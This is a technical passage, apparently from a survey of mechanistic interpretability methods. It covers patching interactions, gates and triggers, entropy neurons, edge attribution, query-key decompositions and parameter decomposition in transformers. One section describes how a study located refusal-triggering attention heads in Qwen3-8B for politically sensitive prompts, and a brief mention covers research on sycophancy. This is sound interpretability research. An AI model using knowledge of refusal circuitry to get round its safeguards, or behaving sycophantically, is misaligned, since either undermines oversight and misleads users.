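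Butler and colleagues applied their method to attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using questions from MMLU. They found that interactions between heads in the same layer became more important in deeper layers. Accounting for interactions also let them remove more heads than LASSO, a standard regression method that gives each head a single weight. So the method finds interactions with practical consequences in a model of reasonable size. However, they tested only one model on one set of questions, and the method requires the researcher to decide which heads to include.

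### Whether to remove the interaction from the score

Denoising has no interaction term, but Vaidvanathan and colleagues argue against switching to it, and their results support them. Denoising would recover head 9.9 and some of the backups, but it would miss the most important gate and nearly all the heads that detect the repeated name. A component's effect in a corrupted setting is also no more real than its effect in a clean one. Vaidvanathan and colleagues recommend reporting the interaction as a finding in its own right, since it shows how far a component's importance depends on the others.

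They compare it to epidemiology, where researchers often study interactions directly. In one study they cite, drinking alcohol appeared to promote infection with a stomach bacterium in younger people and protect against it in older people. Averaging over both groups would have hidden this difference, and adjusting the interaction away would have discarded the most interesting result.

The interaction is also practical to measure, because anyone who patches in both directions can calculate it by subtracting one effect from the other, without running more experiments. A head is a good candidate for a group knockout if its interaction is large and negative, or if its interaction is large and positive and it has almost no denoising effect. Researchers who can't test all 10,296 pairs can start with these heads.

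The interaction is less reliable as a guide to what a head does. The Induction heads and the Negative Name Movers both have positive interactions, yet they relate to the S-Inhibition heads in opposite ways. Three heads with the pattern expected of backups did not respond when the Name Movers failed. Researchers could catch these mistakes in GPT-2 small because Wang and colleagues had already identified the heads' roles. In a model where the roles were unknown, the sign of the interaction would fit several roles, and choosing between them would still require group knockouts.

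## Small components that switch or trigger others

The S-Inhibition heads in GPT-2 small influence which name other heads copy to the output. A component like this can have a large effect while writing very little to the output directly. *Carriers* are components that directly contribute a large share of an output score. A *trigger* activates later components, which then produce most of the effect.

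Suppose a head directly adds 0.1 to a logit difference, and ten later heads each add 1 if the first head is active and nothing otherwise. Removing the first head lowers the logit difference by 10.1, but its direct logit attribution is only 0.1, about 1 percent of that effect. Each later head gets a score ten times as high.

A gate changes the effect of other components, so its own effect depends on them. If the output is $ga$, raising the gate $g$ from 0 to 1 adds 5 when the signal $a$ is 5 and nothing when $a$ is 0. The trigger in the last example, by contrast, has the same effect whatever other signals are present. Researchers often use "gate" for both, so it's worth checking which one an experiment tested.

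### Neurons that turn a head down

*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) describes a very simple kind of gate. Attention heads often put most of their attention on the first token of the text, which adds little to their output. In one version of GPT-2 medium, the median head's output for this token was 19.4 times smaller than its average output for other tokens. Because attention weights sum to one, attending more to the first token reduces the head's output. If a head's attention to that token rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the share left for other tokens falls from 0.5 to 0.1, and the head's output shrinks about fivefold.

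A neuron can cause this by writing a vector that becomes a query matching the first token's key. The study scored each pair of a neuron and a later head by

$$k_{\text{first}} \cdot W_Q\, w_{\text{out}},$$

where $w_{\text{out}}$ is the neuron's output vector, rescaled to length 1. A positive score means that the neuron should turn the head down. To test the neuron in layer 4 with the highest score for head 5.0, the researchers deleted its contribution from that head's input and left everything else alone. The head's attention to the first token fell, and its output grew. The neuron needs no information about the answer to do this. However, the researchers measured the effect on the head and not on the model's predictions, so the test doesn't show how much the gate matters.

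### A trigger in Qwen3-8B

Frank (2026), in *How Alignment Routes*, looked for the attention heads that link the detection of sensitive content to a refusal. The main analysis covers Qwen3-8B, an open model with 1,152 heads, and uses 120 pairs of prompts, each with one prompt on a politically sensitive subject and one matched control. Frank combined four measurements. The head of most interest is 17.17 (L17.H17 in Frank's notation).

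The search began with direct logit attribution, which measured how much each head pushed the output towards words that begin a refusal and away from the first word of the model's answer to the control prompt. Each head's score was the difference between its contributions on the two prompts. Head 17.17 ranked 292nd and contributed less than 1 percent of the total. This method identifies heads that push the output towards a refusal, but it can't show that any of them causes one.

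The low share is not very surprising in a model with 1,152 heads. An equal split would give each head under 0.1 percent, and the later heads that Frank tested also contributed less than 1 percent each. The head ranks 292nd, just outside the top quarter, so direct logit attribution doesn't make it look inactive but gives no reason to pick it out.

For the other measurements, which tracked changes in an outcome, Frank took the model's answer to the control prompt and measured how low a probability the model assigned to that same answer after the sensitive prompt. The answer's average negative log-probability per token is $\ell(s)$ after the sensitive prompt and $\ell(c)$ after the control prompt, so the gap to explain is $\ell(s) - \ell(c)$.

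In the *directional intervention*, Frank found the direction within each head that best matched the difference between sensitive and control prompts in the residual stream, then subtracted five times the head's activation along that direction. This turns an activation of 1 into −4, reversing the signal rather than just removing it. The intervention can show that pushing a head hard along a chosen direction affects the outcome. On an initial set of 24 pairs, head 22.7 had the largest effect, closing 8.8 percent of the gap, and head 17.17 ranked sixth, closing 1.8 percent.

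Frank then took the ten highest-ranked heads and swapped their activations between the two prompts:

$$\text{necessity} = \ell(s) - \ell(s;\, h \leftarrow c), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = \ell(c;\, h \leftarrow s) - \ell(c).$$

Here $h \leftarrow c$ means that head $h$ takes its activation from the control prompt. Necessity and sufficiency are the noising and denoising effects of activation patching, with the sensitive prompt as the clean one. They can show that what the head computes from a particular prompt affects the outcome. Frank uses the term *trigger signature* for a positive result on both. Of the ten heads, 17.17 had the strongest combination, with a necessity of 1.127 percent of the gap and a sufficiency of 0.336 percent.

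These effects are small but very unlikely to be due to chance. In 10,000 trials, Frank randomly reversed the signs of both effects for each prompt pair and recalculated the product of their averages. None reached the real value, even when Frank took the largest product among the ten heads in each trial.

The last measurement tests whether later heads depend on the candidate. Frank set head 17.17's output to zero and recalculated the direct attribution of six later heads. Attribution fell for five of them, by 0.028 for head 22.7, 0.020 for head 23.2, and less than 0.006 for each of the other three. It rose by 0.018 for head 22.6, which offsets nearly a third of the combined fall. Removing almost any head disturbs later ones to some extent, so Frank also removed ten random heads at similar depths, using 20 of the pairs. Removing these heads weakened the later ones by 3.91 percent on average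 and 7.66 percent at most, compared with 10.51 percent for head 17.17.

Frank ran the same four measurements on two smaller models:

| Model | Candidate head | Necessity | Sufficiency | Later heads weakened by removing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 17.17 | 1.13% | 0.34% | 5 of 6 |
| Phi-4-mini | 13.7 | 3.37% | 3.31% | 3 of 5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 13.2 | 8.45% | 1.34% | 2 of 3 |

Frank calls all three heads gates, but the evidence fits "trigger" better, because no experiment varied a separate signal to test whether the head controlled its passage. Subtracting sufficiency from necessity gives the interaction effect, which is about 70 percent of the necessity in Qwen and 84 percent in Gemma, but close to zero in Phi. The Phi head has about the same effect whichever prompt the rest of the network is processing, as expected of a signal that simply adds to others.

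### How far the evidence goes

Swapping head 17.17 leaves about 99 percent of the gap, so most of the explanation must involve other components. In a separate test with a different outcome measure, the most influential MLP layers had several times the head's effect, although a whole layer is much larger than a single head.

Frank swapped only ten of the 1,152 heads, so one of the others could be a stronger trigger. The choice of screen can affect which head a researcher finds. In Llama-3.3-70B, direct logit attribution led to a head with a necessity of 1.3 percent, while another screen led to one with a necessity of 2.0 percent.

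Removing a candidate head often left the generated text unchanged. Human readers judged 33 of Phi's 33 responses to be refusals before Frank removed head 13.7, and 32 of 33 afterward. In Gemma, even intervening on several groups of heads lowered the automated count of refusals only from 30 of 30 to 29 of 30. The human-scored test didn't include head 17.17 in Qwen. A head can therefore affect the probability of an answer and the activity of later heads without visibly changing what the model writes.

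This case doesn't count against activation patching. Direct logit attribution gave no reason to choose head 17.17, but patching in both directions distinguished it from nine other candidates. The head also behaves differently in the two conditions, attending mostly to the sensitive word on sensitive prompts and to punctuation on controls. When Frank compared its average output in the two conditions along the direction that separates them, it ranked second among all heads up to layer 17. A comparison of averages would have found it quite easily if the researcher had looked at the middle of the network instead of the output.

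*Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026) reports a similar failure of direct attribution in a study of why models get signs wrong in mathematics. Some late heads in Gemma had a direct attribution of zero, but removing them still changed how strongly the model favoured the wrong sign in one set of problems, because they acted through later MLPs. No single head accounted for the errors.

### Separate heads for whether and where

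Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested gating more directly in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* by altering the gate and the signal separately. They added a vector representing a concept to the residual stream at one of ten positions, without changing the text. The model had to name the position or answer that nothing had happened. The study covers three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families.

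Zou and colleagues patched heads one at a time to find those that select which position the model reports. Patching most heads had almost no effect on accuracy, and the largest drops came from one or two heads in a single later layer. They call these *router heads*, because redirecting their attention to another position often made the model report that position.

An optimisation procedure chose the gate heads as the set of 32 middle-layer heads that most raised or lowered the rate of position reports when patched together. These heads make up about 3 to 4 percent of each model's heads.

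When the gate heads had activations from a vector at one position and the router heads had activations from a vector at another, the model usually reported the routers' position. Restoring the gate heads to their undisturbed state suppressed the reports. This is good evidence of a gate, because the router heads still supplied a location but it mostly stopped reaching the answer.

The researchers found both groups by patching, but they identified the gate by patching many heads together. They chose those heads for their combined effect, so the search can't show that each of the 32 matters. It's also unclear what these heads do on ordinary text, because the researchers inserted the disturbance themselves.

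*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) uses the same words for almost the opposite of Frank's arrangement, in which the gate comes early and the carriers late. In this paper, early "evidence carriers" respond to the inserted vector, and later "gates" promote the answer "No" unless the carriers suppress them.

### Neurons that change the model's confidence

A gate can also act on the whole residual stream by increasing the scale $s$ of the final normalisation. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* named neurons that appeared to do this *entropy neurons*, because they spread out the predicted probabilities. The researchers noticed one in GPT-2 medium with very large output weights and almost no direct effect on the logits. Training penalises large weights, so they suspected the neuron was useful in some other way.

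Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, worked out how these neurons operate. The unembedding matrix nearly ignores a few directions in the stream, about a dozen out of 768 in GPT-2 small, and entropy neurons write almost entirely along them. Let $u$ be the part of the stream that the unembedding reads and $v$ the part that an entropy neuron adds. Leaving out constant terms,

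$$\mathrm{logit}_t \approx \frac{W_U[t] \cdot u}{s}, \qquad s \propto \sqrt{|u|^2 + |v|^2}.$$

The neuron's output $v$ appears only in the scale. For example, if $u$ has length 3 and $v$ has length 4, the stream's length rises from 3 to 5, and every logit shrinks to three-fifths of its previous value:

| Token | Logit without the neuron | Probability | Logit with the neuron | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
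| A | 5 | 87.6% | 3.0 | 74.0% |
| B | 3 | 11.8% | 1.8 | 22.3% |
| C | 0 | 0.6% | 0 | 3.7% |

Token A is still the most likely, but the model is less confident. The neuron's direct logit attribution is zero, because the unembedding maps $v$ to zero and the method treats the scale as fixed. The logit difference between A and B has fallen from 2 to 1.2, so ablation would detect the neuron, unless the researcher only checked whether the top answer changed.

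To test this explanation, Stolfo and colleagues set neurons to their average activation and measured the change in the model's loss, first letting the scale change and then holding it fixed. For 100 random neurons, the two results hardly differed. For six entropy neurons, holding the scale fixed made the effect much smaller, and in some cases removed most of it. They also found entropy neurons in several other models, including one with 7 billion parameters.

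Repeated text provides a good example of what entropy neurons do, because models become very confident when predicting it. When Stolfo and colleagues stopped neuron 11.2378 of GPT-2 small from rising above its earlier average during the repeated part, the entropy of the predictions fell by up to 70 percent. The neuron had been lowering the model's confidence, which limits the loss when a confident prediction is wrong. Entropy neurons also had the largest changes in activation of any final-layer neurons during repetition, so a difference of means would find them easily, although direct logit attribution doesn't.

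In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) ran a more direct test. They replaced the normalisation in GPT-2 models with a fixed scale and retrained the models briefly. Ablating the three strongest entropy neurons raised the loss in the original GPT-2 medium but had no effect in the altered version. The same amount of retraining with the normalisation left in place also weakened the neurons, so retraining may explain part of the change.

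They also show that the fixed-scale assumption causes errors for ordinary components. Across the attention heads of GPT-2 small, direct logit attribution differed from the true direct effect by an average of 49 percent of that effect's typical size, while in the altered model the error was zero.

Later work suggests that entropy neurons do slightly more than rescale. Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025), in *Context Copying Modulation*, gave models false statements to repeat, such as "Kentucky's official language is Japanese", and ablated the entropy neurons in the last layer. Phi-1.5 completed the sentence with "English" before the ablation and "Japanese" afterward. Such switches were rare. Among Phi-1.5's answers that had matched neither the false statement nor what the model had learned in training, 2.5 percent changed to the false statement, compared with 0.3 percent when random neurons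 were ablated.

These models always chose the token with the highest logit, and dividing every logit by the same number can't change which is highest. So either the neurons slightly favour some tokens, or the constant terms left out of the formula decide some close cases. Tighidet and colleagues also found that entropy neurons in Llama-3-8B have fairly small output weights, so a search for large weights would miss them. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found largely the same entropy neurons in models before and after post-training, the further training that turns a raw language model into an assistant.

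### When routing weights mislead

Reading the strength of each connection might reveal small components that matter because they control what other components receive. Some newer models let researchers read these strengths. With *attention residuals*, which Chen and colleagues proposed in 2026, each attention or MLP sublayer receives a weighted average of earlier states instead of their plain sum, and the model computes the weights from the input.

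Javadov (2026), in *When Does Routing Become Interpretable?*, tested whether these weights show which sources matter. The model has 0.6 billion parameters and groups its layers into blocks. Each sublayer draws on the original token embedding, the current block, the block just completed and older blocks. To remove a source, Javadov set its weight to zero and rescaled the others to sum to one. With weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, removing the last leaves about 0.67 and 0.33. Over 200 questions that asked the model to look up a value in a short list, he compared each source's average weight with how far removing it lowered the log-probability of the right answer:

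| Source | Weight in attention | Loss in attention | Weight in MLPs | Loss in MLPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token embedding | 0.195 | 0.13 | 0.228 | 6.38 |
| Block just completed | 0.099 | 0.02 | 0.085 | 0.06 |
| Older blocks | 0.368 | 1.89 | 0.083 | −0.19 |
| Current block | 0.338 | 2.44 | 0.603 | 1.25 |

The block just completed has a weight of about 0.09 and almost no effect. In the MLPs, the embedding has less than half the weight of the current block but five times its effect. Nearly all of that effect comes from the first third of the layers, so you can't see this pattern in an average over the whole model.

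There is no reason to expect a close match, because a weight doesn't reflect the size of the vector it multiplies or how the sublayer uses that vector. A weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 50 contributes more than a weight of 0.6 on a vector of length 5.

In both kinds of sublayer, the weights still put the four sources in the right order, except that they swap the top two. But four sources are too few to say much about the order, and the weights are poor guides to the size of an effect. Javadov measured the weights only at the final token, whereas the ablations don't seem to have been limited to it, which could account for some of the mismatch.

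This evidence comes from a single small model on an artificial task, and the model answered only 54 percent of the questions correctly. Javadov also points out that a source may carry information even if removing it has no effect, since other sources may be able to replace it.

Attention weights in ordinary transformers can mislead in the same way. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026), which studies how models come to agree with users too readily, found that the attention pattern of head 26.12 changed more than that of any other head. The change had no causal role, and the study concludes that it resulted from a state already present in the residual stream.

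## Methods that score connections instead of components

Swapping a component's activation changes what every later component receives from it. The resulting score measures how much the component matters but doesn't identify which of its connections carry the effect. Several methods therefore score the connections, which researchers call *edges*.

### Path patching

*Path patching* changes what one component sends to one other component, without changing what it sends to the rest. Wang and colleagues used it to trace the Mary and John circuit, and *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) credits Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues with extending it to any number of paths. Tan and colleagues describe the version for a single pair of heads, a sender $u$ and a receiver $v$. Let $r_v(x)$ be the residual stream that $v$ reads on prompt $x$.

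1. Run the model on the clean prompt $x$ and the corrupted prompt $x'$, and save the sender's output on each.
2. Replace only the sender's part of the receiver's input: $r_v^* = r_v(x) - a_u(x) + a_u(x')$. The subtraction works because the stream is a sum.
3. Run the receiver alone on $r_v^*$ and save its output.
4. Run the clean prompt again, overwrite the receiver's output with the saved one, and let everything after the receiver recompute. The fall in the logit difference is the edge's score.

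Suppose the sender's activation is 4 on the clean prompt and 1 on the corrupted one. For each unit from the sender, receiver A adds 0.5 to the logit difference and receiver B subtracts 0.4. Path patching scores the edge to A at 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 and the edge to B at 3 × (−0.4) = −1.2. These two large effects nearly cancel when the whole component is patched, giving a score of only 0.3, so a researcher who ranked components might well discard the sender.

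An attention head can also count as three receivers, because its queries, keys and values are computed from the residual stream with separate matrices. Patching them separately shows whether a sender changes where the head attends or the information it moves from there.

The drawback is that each edge needs its own patched run on every pair of prompts. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges between its heads, MLP layers, token embedding and output, counting queries, keys and values separately.

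### Edge attribution patching

*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) introduced a cheaper method, *edge attribution patching*, to replace an automated search that tested edges by exact patching. It applies the straight-line approximation of ordinary attribution patching to a single edge:

$$E_{u \to v} \approx \big(a_u(x) - a_u(x')\big) \cdot \nabla_{r_v}\, y(x).$$

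The formula for an edge differs from the formula for a component only in taking the gradient with respect to the receiver's input instead of the sender's output. It also requires the same amount of computation. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) points out that two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to score every edge.

By the chain rule, the scores of all the edges leaving a component add up to its ordinary attribution-patching score, if the output counts as a receiver. In the example above, the edge scores of 1.5 and −1.2 add up to 0.3. Breaking a component's score down by edge is most useful when the edge scores have opposite signs.

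The gradient can be misleading when the response isn't straight, so a common variant averages it over several points between the two prompts. If $x_k$ stands for token vectors that are a fraction $k/Z$ of the way from the corrupted prompt to the clean one, then

$$E^{\mathrm{IG}}_{u \to v} \approx \big(a_u(x) - a_u(x')\big) \cdot \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{k=1}^{Z} \nabla_{r_v}\, y(x_k).$$

IG stands for integrated gradients. Averaging the gradients also changes how the method treats interactions, because the whole network moves between the two states along with the sender. Suppose the output is $ga$, and both $g$ and $a$ rise from 0 to 1. Noising $a$ gives a score of 1, and denoising it gives 0. The gradient with respect to $a$ is $g$, which averages one half over the path, so with many steps each partner gets a score of about one half. This makes a component that needs a partner less likely to drop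 out of the ranking.

### How well edge scores do

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, built a benchmark that compares such methods on the same models, tasks and prompt pairs. Each method ranks the edges or components, and the benchmark builds circuits of ten sizes from the ranking, from 0.1 percent of the model's edges to all of them. It then sets everything outside the circuit to its value on the paired prompt and measures how much of the model's logit difference survives:

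$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}.$$

Here $m$ is the logit difference, $N$ the full model, and $\varnothing$ the model with every component overwritten. One of the benchmark's two scores is the average distance between $f$ and 1 across circuit sizes, so 0 is best. A method whose circuits kept 90 percent of the logit difference at every size would score 0.1.

| Method | GPT-2 small, indirect object | Qwen-2.5 0.5B, indirect object | Llama-3.1 8B, indirect object | Llama-3.1 8B, easy science questions |
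|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | not run | not run |
| Edge attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| The same with integrated gradients | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| Attribution patching of components | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.69 |
| The same with integrated gradients | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.67 |

Edge rankings scored much higher than component rankings, which were hardly better than random edges on the science questions. But much of the gap comes from how the benchmark measures circuit size. Including a component counts as including all its outgoing edges. A head in the first layer of GPT-2 small has 409 of them, about 1.3 percent of the total, so a circuit limited to 1 percent of the edges can't include it. Mueller and colleagues give this as the likely reason for the poor component scores. The result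 shows that edges describe a circuit more economically, but not that component scores pick the wrong components.

The row for exact edge patching is more relevant here, because this method computes each edge's true effect yet did far worse on Qwen than the approximations. Mueller and colleagues also trained a small model to implement a known circuit, and measured how reliably each method ranked the true edges above the others (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance). Exact patching scored 0.28, while edge attribution patching scored 0.73. They ran the exact method on fewer examples because it is slow, which may partly explain its poor results. They also suggest that it does badly because it tests each edge alone, and removing many edges together can have a quite different effect. But attribution methods also test edges separately, so that can't be the whole explanation.

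*When Attribution Patching Lies* mentions two newer scoring rules, RelP and EAP-GP, that improve the circuits further. The choice of output measure also matters. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) studies anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to stay close to a number mentioned earlier. It first checks that its output measure follows this behaviour, then scores both components and edges.

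### When the sender doesn't change

Every edge score above contains the change in the sender's output. If the sender's output is the same on both prompts, the score is exactly zero. Exact path patching also gives zero, because it replaces the output with an identical one.

This matters most when a gate changes the strength of a connection. Suppose a sender's output is 2 on both prompts, but a head passes on one tenth of it on one prompt and nine tenths on the other. The edge scores zero even though the amount that arrives rises from 0.2 to 1.8. The edges that changed the head's attention get the credit instead. In the Mary and John sentence, the edges from head 4.11 at "went" to the Induction heads score zero when only the second name changes, however much those heads depend on them.

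A good benchmark score doesn't rule out this problem. The benchmark tests a circuit by overwriting everything outside it with values from the paired prompt. Overwriting head 4.11's output at "went" with an identical value would change nothing, so a method can leave out the head's edges without hurting its score. Averages over many prompts would avoid the problem, because they replace the record of "John" even when the two prompts share it. Mueller and colleagues scored edges with averages, and the result on GPT-2 small was worse, at 0.29 instead of 0.03. They expected such a loss because the evaluation itself uses paired prompts.

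*Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, recommends circuit discovery for finding routes between layers that component rankings can miss. It lists sensitivity to the choice of contrasting inputs as the method's main limitation.

### Splitting an attention score into pairs

Edges into a head's queries and keys show that a sender affects the head's attention, but not what it has to be matched with. The attention score itself contains that information. Let $x_i$ be the stream at the position that sends the query and $x_j$ the stream at the position that supplies the key. Before scaling, the score is

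$$q_i \cdot k_j = x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, x_j.$$

This is *bilinear*, meaning that it is linear in either vector while the other stays fixed. Now write each stream as a sum of *features*, directions that stand for something recognisable, such as "name of an aunt or uncle". If feature $f_m$ has activation $\alpha_m$ on the query side and feature $g_n$ has activation $\beta_n$ on the key side, the score becomes a sum over pairs:

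$$q_i \cdot k_j = \sum_{m,n} \alpha_m\, \beta_n\, \big(f_m^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, g_n\big).$$

The term in brackets is the coupling between two features, which depends only on the weights. If the query-side activation is 2, the key-side activation is 3 and the coupling is 0.5, the pair contributes 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3 to the score. If the query-side activation drops to 0, so does the contribution, even though the key-side feature is as active as before.

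How much a contribution of 3 changes attention depends on how the model scales scores and on what other positions gain. GPT-2 small divides scores by 8, so the 3 becomes 0.375. This multiplies the odds of attending to this position instead of another by about 1.45 if the other position gains nothing. If every position gained the same amount, softmax would cancel the gain and attention would not change.

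### Why attribution graphs left this out

An *attribution graph* maps how features influence one another and the output on a single prompt. The AI company Anthropic developed these graphs for its Claude models using *transcoders*, which are trained to replace MLP layers. Most of a transcoder's features are inactive on any given input. The researchers treated the attention weights as constants so that the influence of one feature on another would be linear.

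Freezing attention removes gates that work through attention from the graph. In a product $ga$, holding $g$ constant leaves an edge from $a$ to the output but none from whatever set $g$. Similarly, a graph with frozen attention shows what information a head carried, but not why the head attended to that position. For example, one prompt mentions visits to "Aunt Sally" in its first sentence and breaks off after the word "Aunt" in its second. Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally", and the original graph has a strong edge from the earlier "Sally" to this answer. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* that this explains very little, because the interesting question is why the model attended to "Sally".

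Their remedy has two parts. *Query-key attribution* lists the feature pairs that contribute most to a head's attention score, using the formula above. The features come from *sparse autoencoders*, small networks that learn to rewrite the stream as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. The second part works out which heads carry each edge. For a source feature with activation $a_s$ and direction $v_s$ and a target feature with activation $a_t$ and direction $v_t$, head $h$ contributes

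$$a_s\, a_t\, \big(v_t^\top W_O^h W_V^h\, v_s\big)\, A^h_{ts},$$

where $A^h_{ts}$ is the head's attention from the target's position to the source's.

The second part would be impractical without further changes, because the number of possible routes through heads between two features grows exponentially with the number of layers separating them. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by placing autoencoder features at every layer, so that each edge crosses only one layer. However, edges through MLP layers are then no longer linear and may hold only for the prompt under study.

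In the "Aunt Sally" case, the researchers chose between 3 and 10 percent of the heads and removed the aunt-or-uncle features from the keys at "Sally", leaving the values unchanged. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts instead. When the researchers also froze the attention of all the other heads, they needed fewer than half as many heads for the same effect. They suspect that without this freezing, later heads make up for the ones that stop attending, as some heads did in the Mary and John circuit.

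A researcher learns more from pairs of features than from a list of active ones, as a longer name shows. With "Aunt Mary Sue", query-side "Mary" features matched key-side features for "the word after Mary", and aunt-or-uncle features on one side matched aunt-or-uncle features on the other. The cross terms, such as "Mary" with aunt-or-uncle, contributed little to attention, even though all four kinds of feature were active.

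### The banana example

In their most relevant case, the model answers "Yes" when asked whether the colour of a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. In both graphs, the features behind the answer received strong input from features at the word "banana", but the differences between those inputs didn't explain the different answers.

The heads that carried the input did differ. One set, which the researchers call *concordance heads*, attends from the colour to "banana" when the two fit, and another set, the *discordance heads*, does so when they don't. The banana-yellow pair raises the concordance heads' score and lowers the discordance heads' score, and the banana-red pair does the reverse.

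"Banana" comes before the colour, so the model computes the same thing at that word in both questions, as with head 4.11 at "went". Comparing averages or patching at "Banana" would find nothing, and every edge leaving it would score zero. The word still matters for the answer, because the model has to match the colour with it.

Standard methods would still find part of the mechanism, because the colour features and the output of the concordance and discordance heads differ between the questions. They would miss the other half of the match.

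To test the account, Kamath and colleagues reduced one "yellow" feature and added one "red" feature only on the query side of these heads. Attention shifted from the concordance heads to the discordance heads, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". Scaling the output of even one of these heads could change the answer. The same heads appeared to check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23.

This is strong evidence for the prompts they studied, but they studied only a handful. The method also explains attention scores instead of attention weights, which depend on how the scores at different positions compare. A head may attend to one word mainly because something lowers the scores of all the others, and finding such an effect still takes manual inspection. The researchers couldn't work out how the model recognised the right answer to a multiple-choice question, because the part of the stream that the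 features didn't capture obscured the inputs from other words.

### Comparing queries and keys directly

Sparse autoencoders are expensive to train and their features may not be the ones that a head uses. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, do without them. They collect queries $q$ together with keys that match them in some chosen respect and keys that don't, while keeping everything else the same as far as possible, and subtract the average products:

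$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}[q k^\top \mid \text{match}] - \mathbb{E}[q k^\top \mid \text{no match}].$$

A *singular value decomposition* splits a matrix into pairs of directions, ordered by strength. Here, each pair consists of a query direction and its matching key direction. The number of strong pairs shows how many dimensions the property takes up.

This method detects the kind of change that comparing averages missed in the two-unit example. If the two units are the query and the key, their average product is +1 when they match and −1 when they don't, so $\Delta C$ is 2. The method succeeds because the researcher has specified which two quantities to multiply.

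Lee and colleagues first tested their method on single attention heads that they had trained to find an item by two hidden properties. When the head had more dimensions than the two properties needed, the method recovered the right number of dimensions for each property. Swapping two items' key coordinates for both properties moved all of the attention from one item to the other. The method no longer separated the properties correctly when the head had too few dimensions and represented them in shared ones.

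They then studied Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-4B. Some heads in these models pick out the items in a list that belong to a category, such as fruits. In Llama, each of five categories took up a single dimension. Swapping two items' key coordinates in these five dimensions moved much more of the attention from one category to another than swapping them in five random dimensions, but it didn't move all of it.

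The single dimension is not very surprising, because the researchers don't subtract the averages of $q$ and $k$ before multiplying. If all the queries about fruit are nearly the same vector $\bar q$, then $\Delta C$ is close to $\bar q$ times the difference between the average keys, and a product of that form always has one dimension. In this case, taking the difference between the average keys would probably have found about the same direction. The method's main advantage over that simpler calculation comes when both the queries and the keys vary.

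In the second experiment, both sides vary. The model reads a list such as "the hat is in box O, the jam is in box Z" and has to say which box holds the jam. Heads can use the order of the items or the identity of the word. Order took up two or three dimensions, and identity took up nine or ten. Changing either one moved some of the attention to a different box, and changing both moved most of it.

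Because the score is linear in the query, the researchers can also split it into a part due to order, a part due to identity and a remainder. The remainder is the part that the two features don't explain, which most rankings don't report. If the two features overlap, the split depends on which one the researchers remove first. A more basic limitation is that they have to name the property in advance, so they can use the method to test a suspected match but not to search for unknown ones.

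### Signals that cause attention

Another way to split the score uses only the head's own weights. A singular value decomposition of the combined query-key matrix gives

$$W_Q^\top W_K = \sum_{k=1}^{d_h} \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^\top, \qquad q_i \cdot k_j = \sum_{k=1}^{d_h} \sigma_k\, (x_i \cdot u_k)(v_k \cdot x_j).$$

In GPT-2 small, this sum has at most 64 terms, although the residual stream has 768 dimensions. Each term multiplies one number from the query side by one from the key side. Since the stream is a sum of what earlier components wrote, a researcher can split each of these numbers into contributions from those components.

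In *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, Franco and Crovella (2025) study why a head attends from one token to another. They look for the smallest set of earlier components and the smallest set of directions such that the head wouldn't have attended there if those components hadn't written in those directions. They call the contents of these directions *signals*. To account for softmax, they measure how far the head's attention score for one token exceeds its average score for the others.

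The method compares a run with the same run minus a signal, rather than with a run on a second prompt, so it can identify a component whose output never changes between prompts. If an induction head attends to "went" because of what head 4.11 wrote there, head 4.11 is part of the explanation, even if it would have written the same thing on another prompt.

An earlier version of the method, *Sparse Attention Decomposition* (2024), traced parts of the Mary and John circuit and found details that previous studies had missed, including redundant paths. Franco and Crovella then recover a circuit for an individual prompt from a single forward pass, and report a surprising amount of coordination between heads. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Tassis and colleagues, 2026) improves the procedure, which needs neither patching nor trained replacement parts.

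*Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) argues that the singular directions correspond to features. This isn't obvious, because singular directions are always at right angles to one another, whereas a model's features needn't be, and the choice of directions is arbitrary when two terms have equal strength. If the directions didn't correspond to features, the method could still identify the right components, but the signals would be harder to interpret. The method also explains only attention, and a head may attend somewhere for a clear reason without affecting the model's output, so a researcher still has to test whether the head matters.

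### Dividing up the weights

All these methods start from the architecture's own parts, such as heads. But a single function may involve several heads, and one head may have several functions. *Parameter decomposition* looks for better parts by dividing up the weights.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied it to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They write each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces plus a small remainder:

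$$W = \sum_c U_c V_c^\top + \Delta.$$

Each piece detects one direction in its input ($V_c$) and writes one direction in response ($U_c$). Optimisation adjusts the pieces so that any input needs as few of them as possible, and a second network learns to predict which pieces each input needs.

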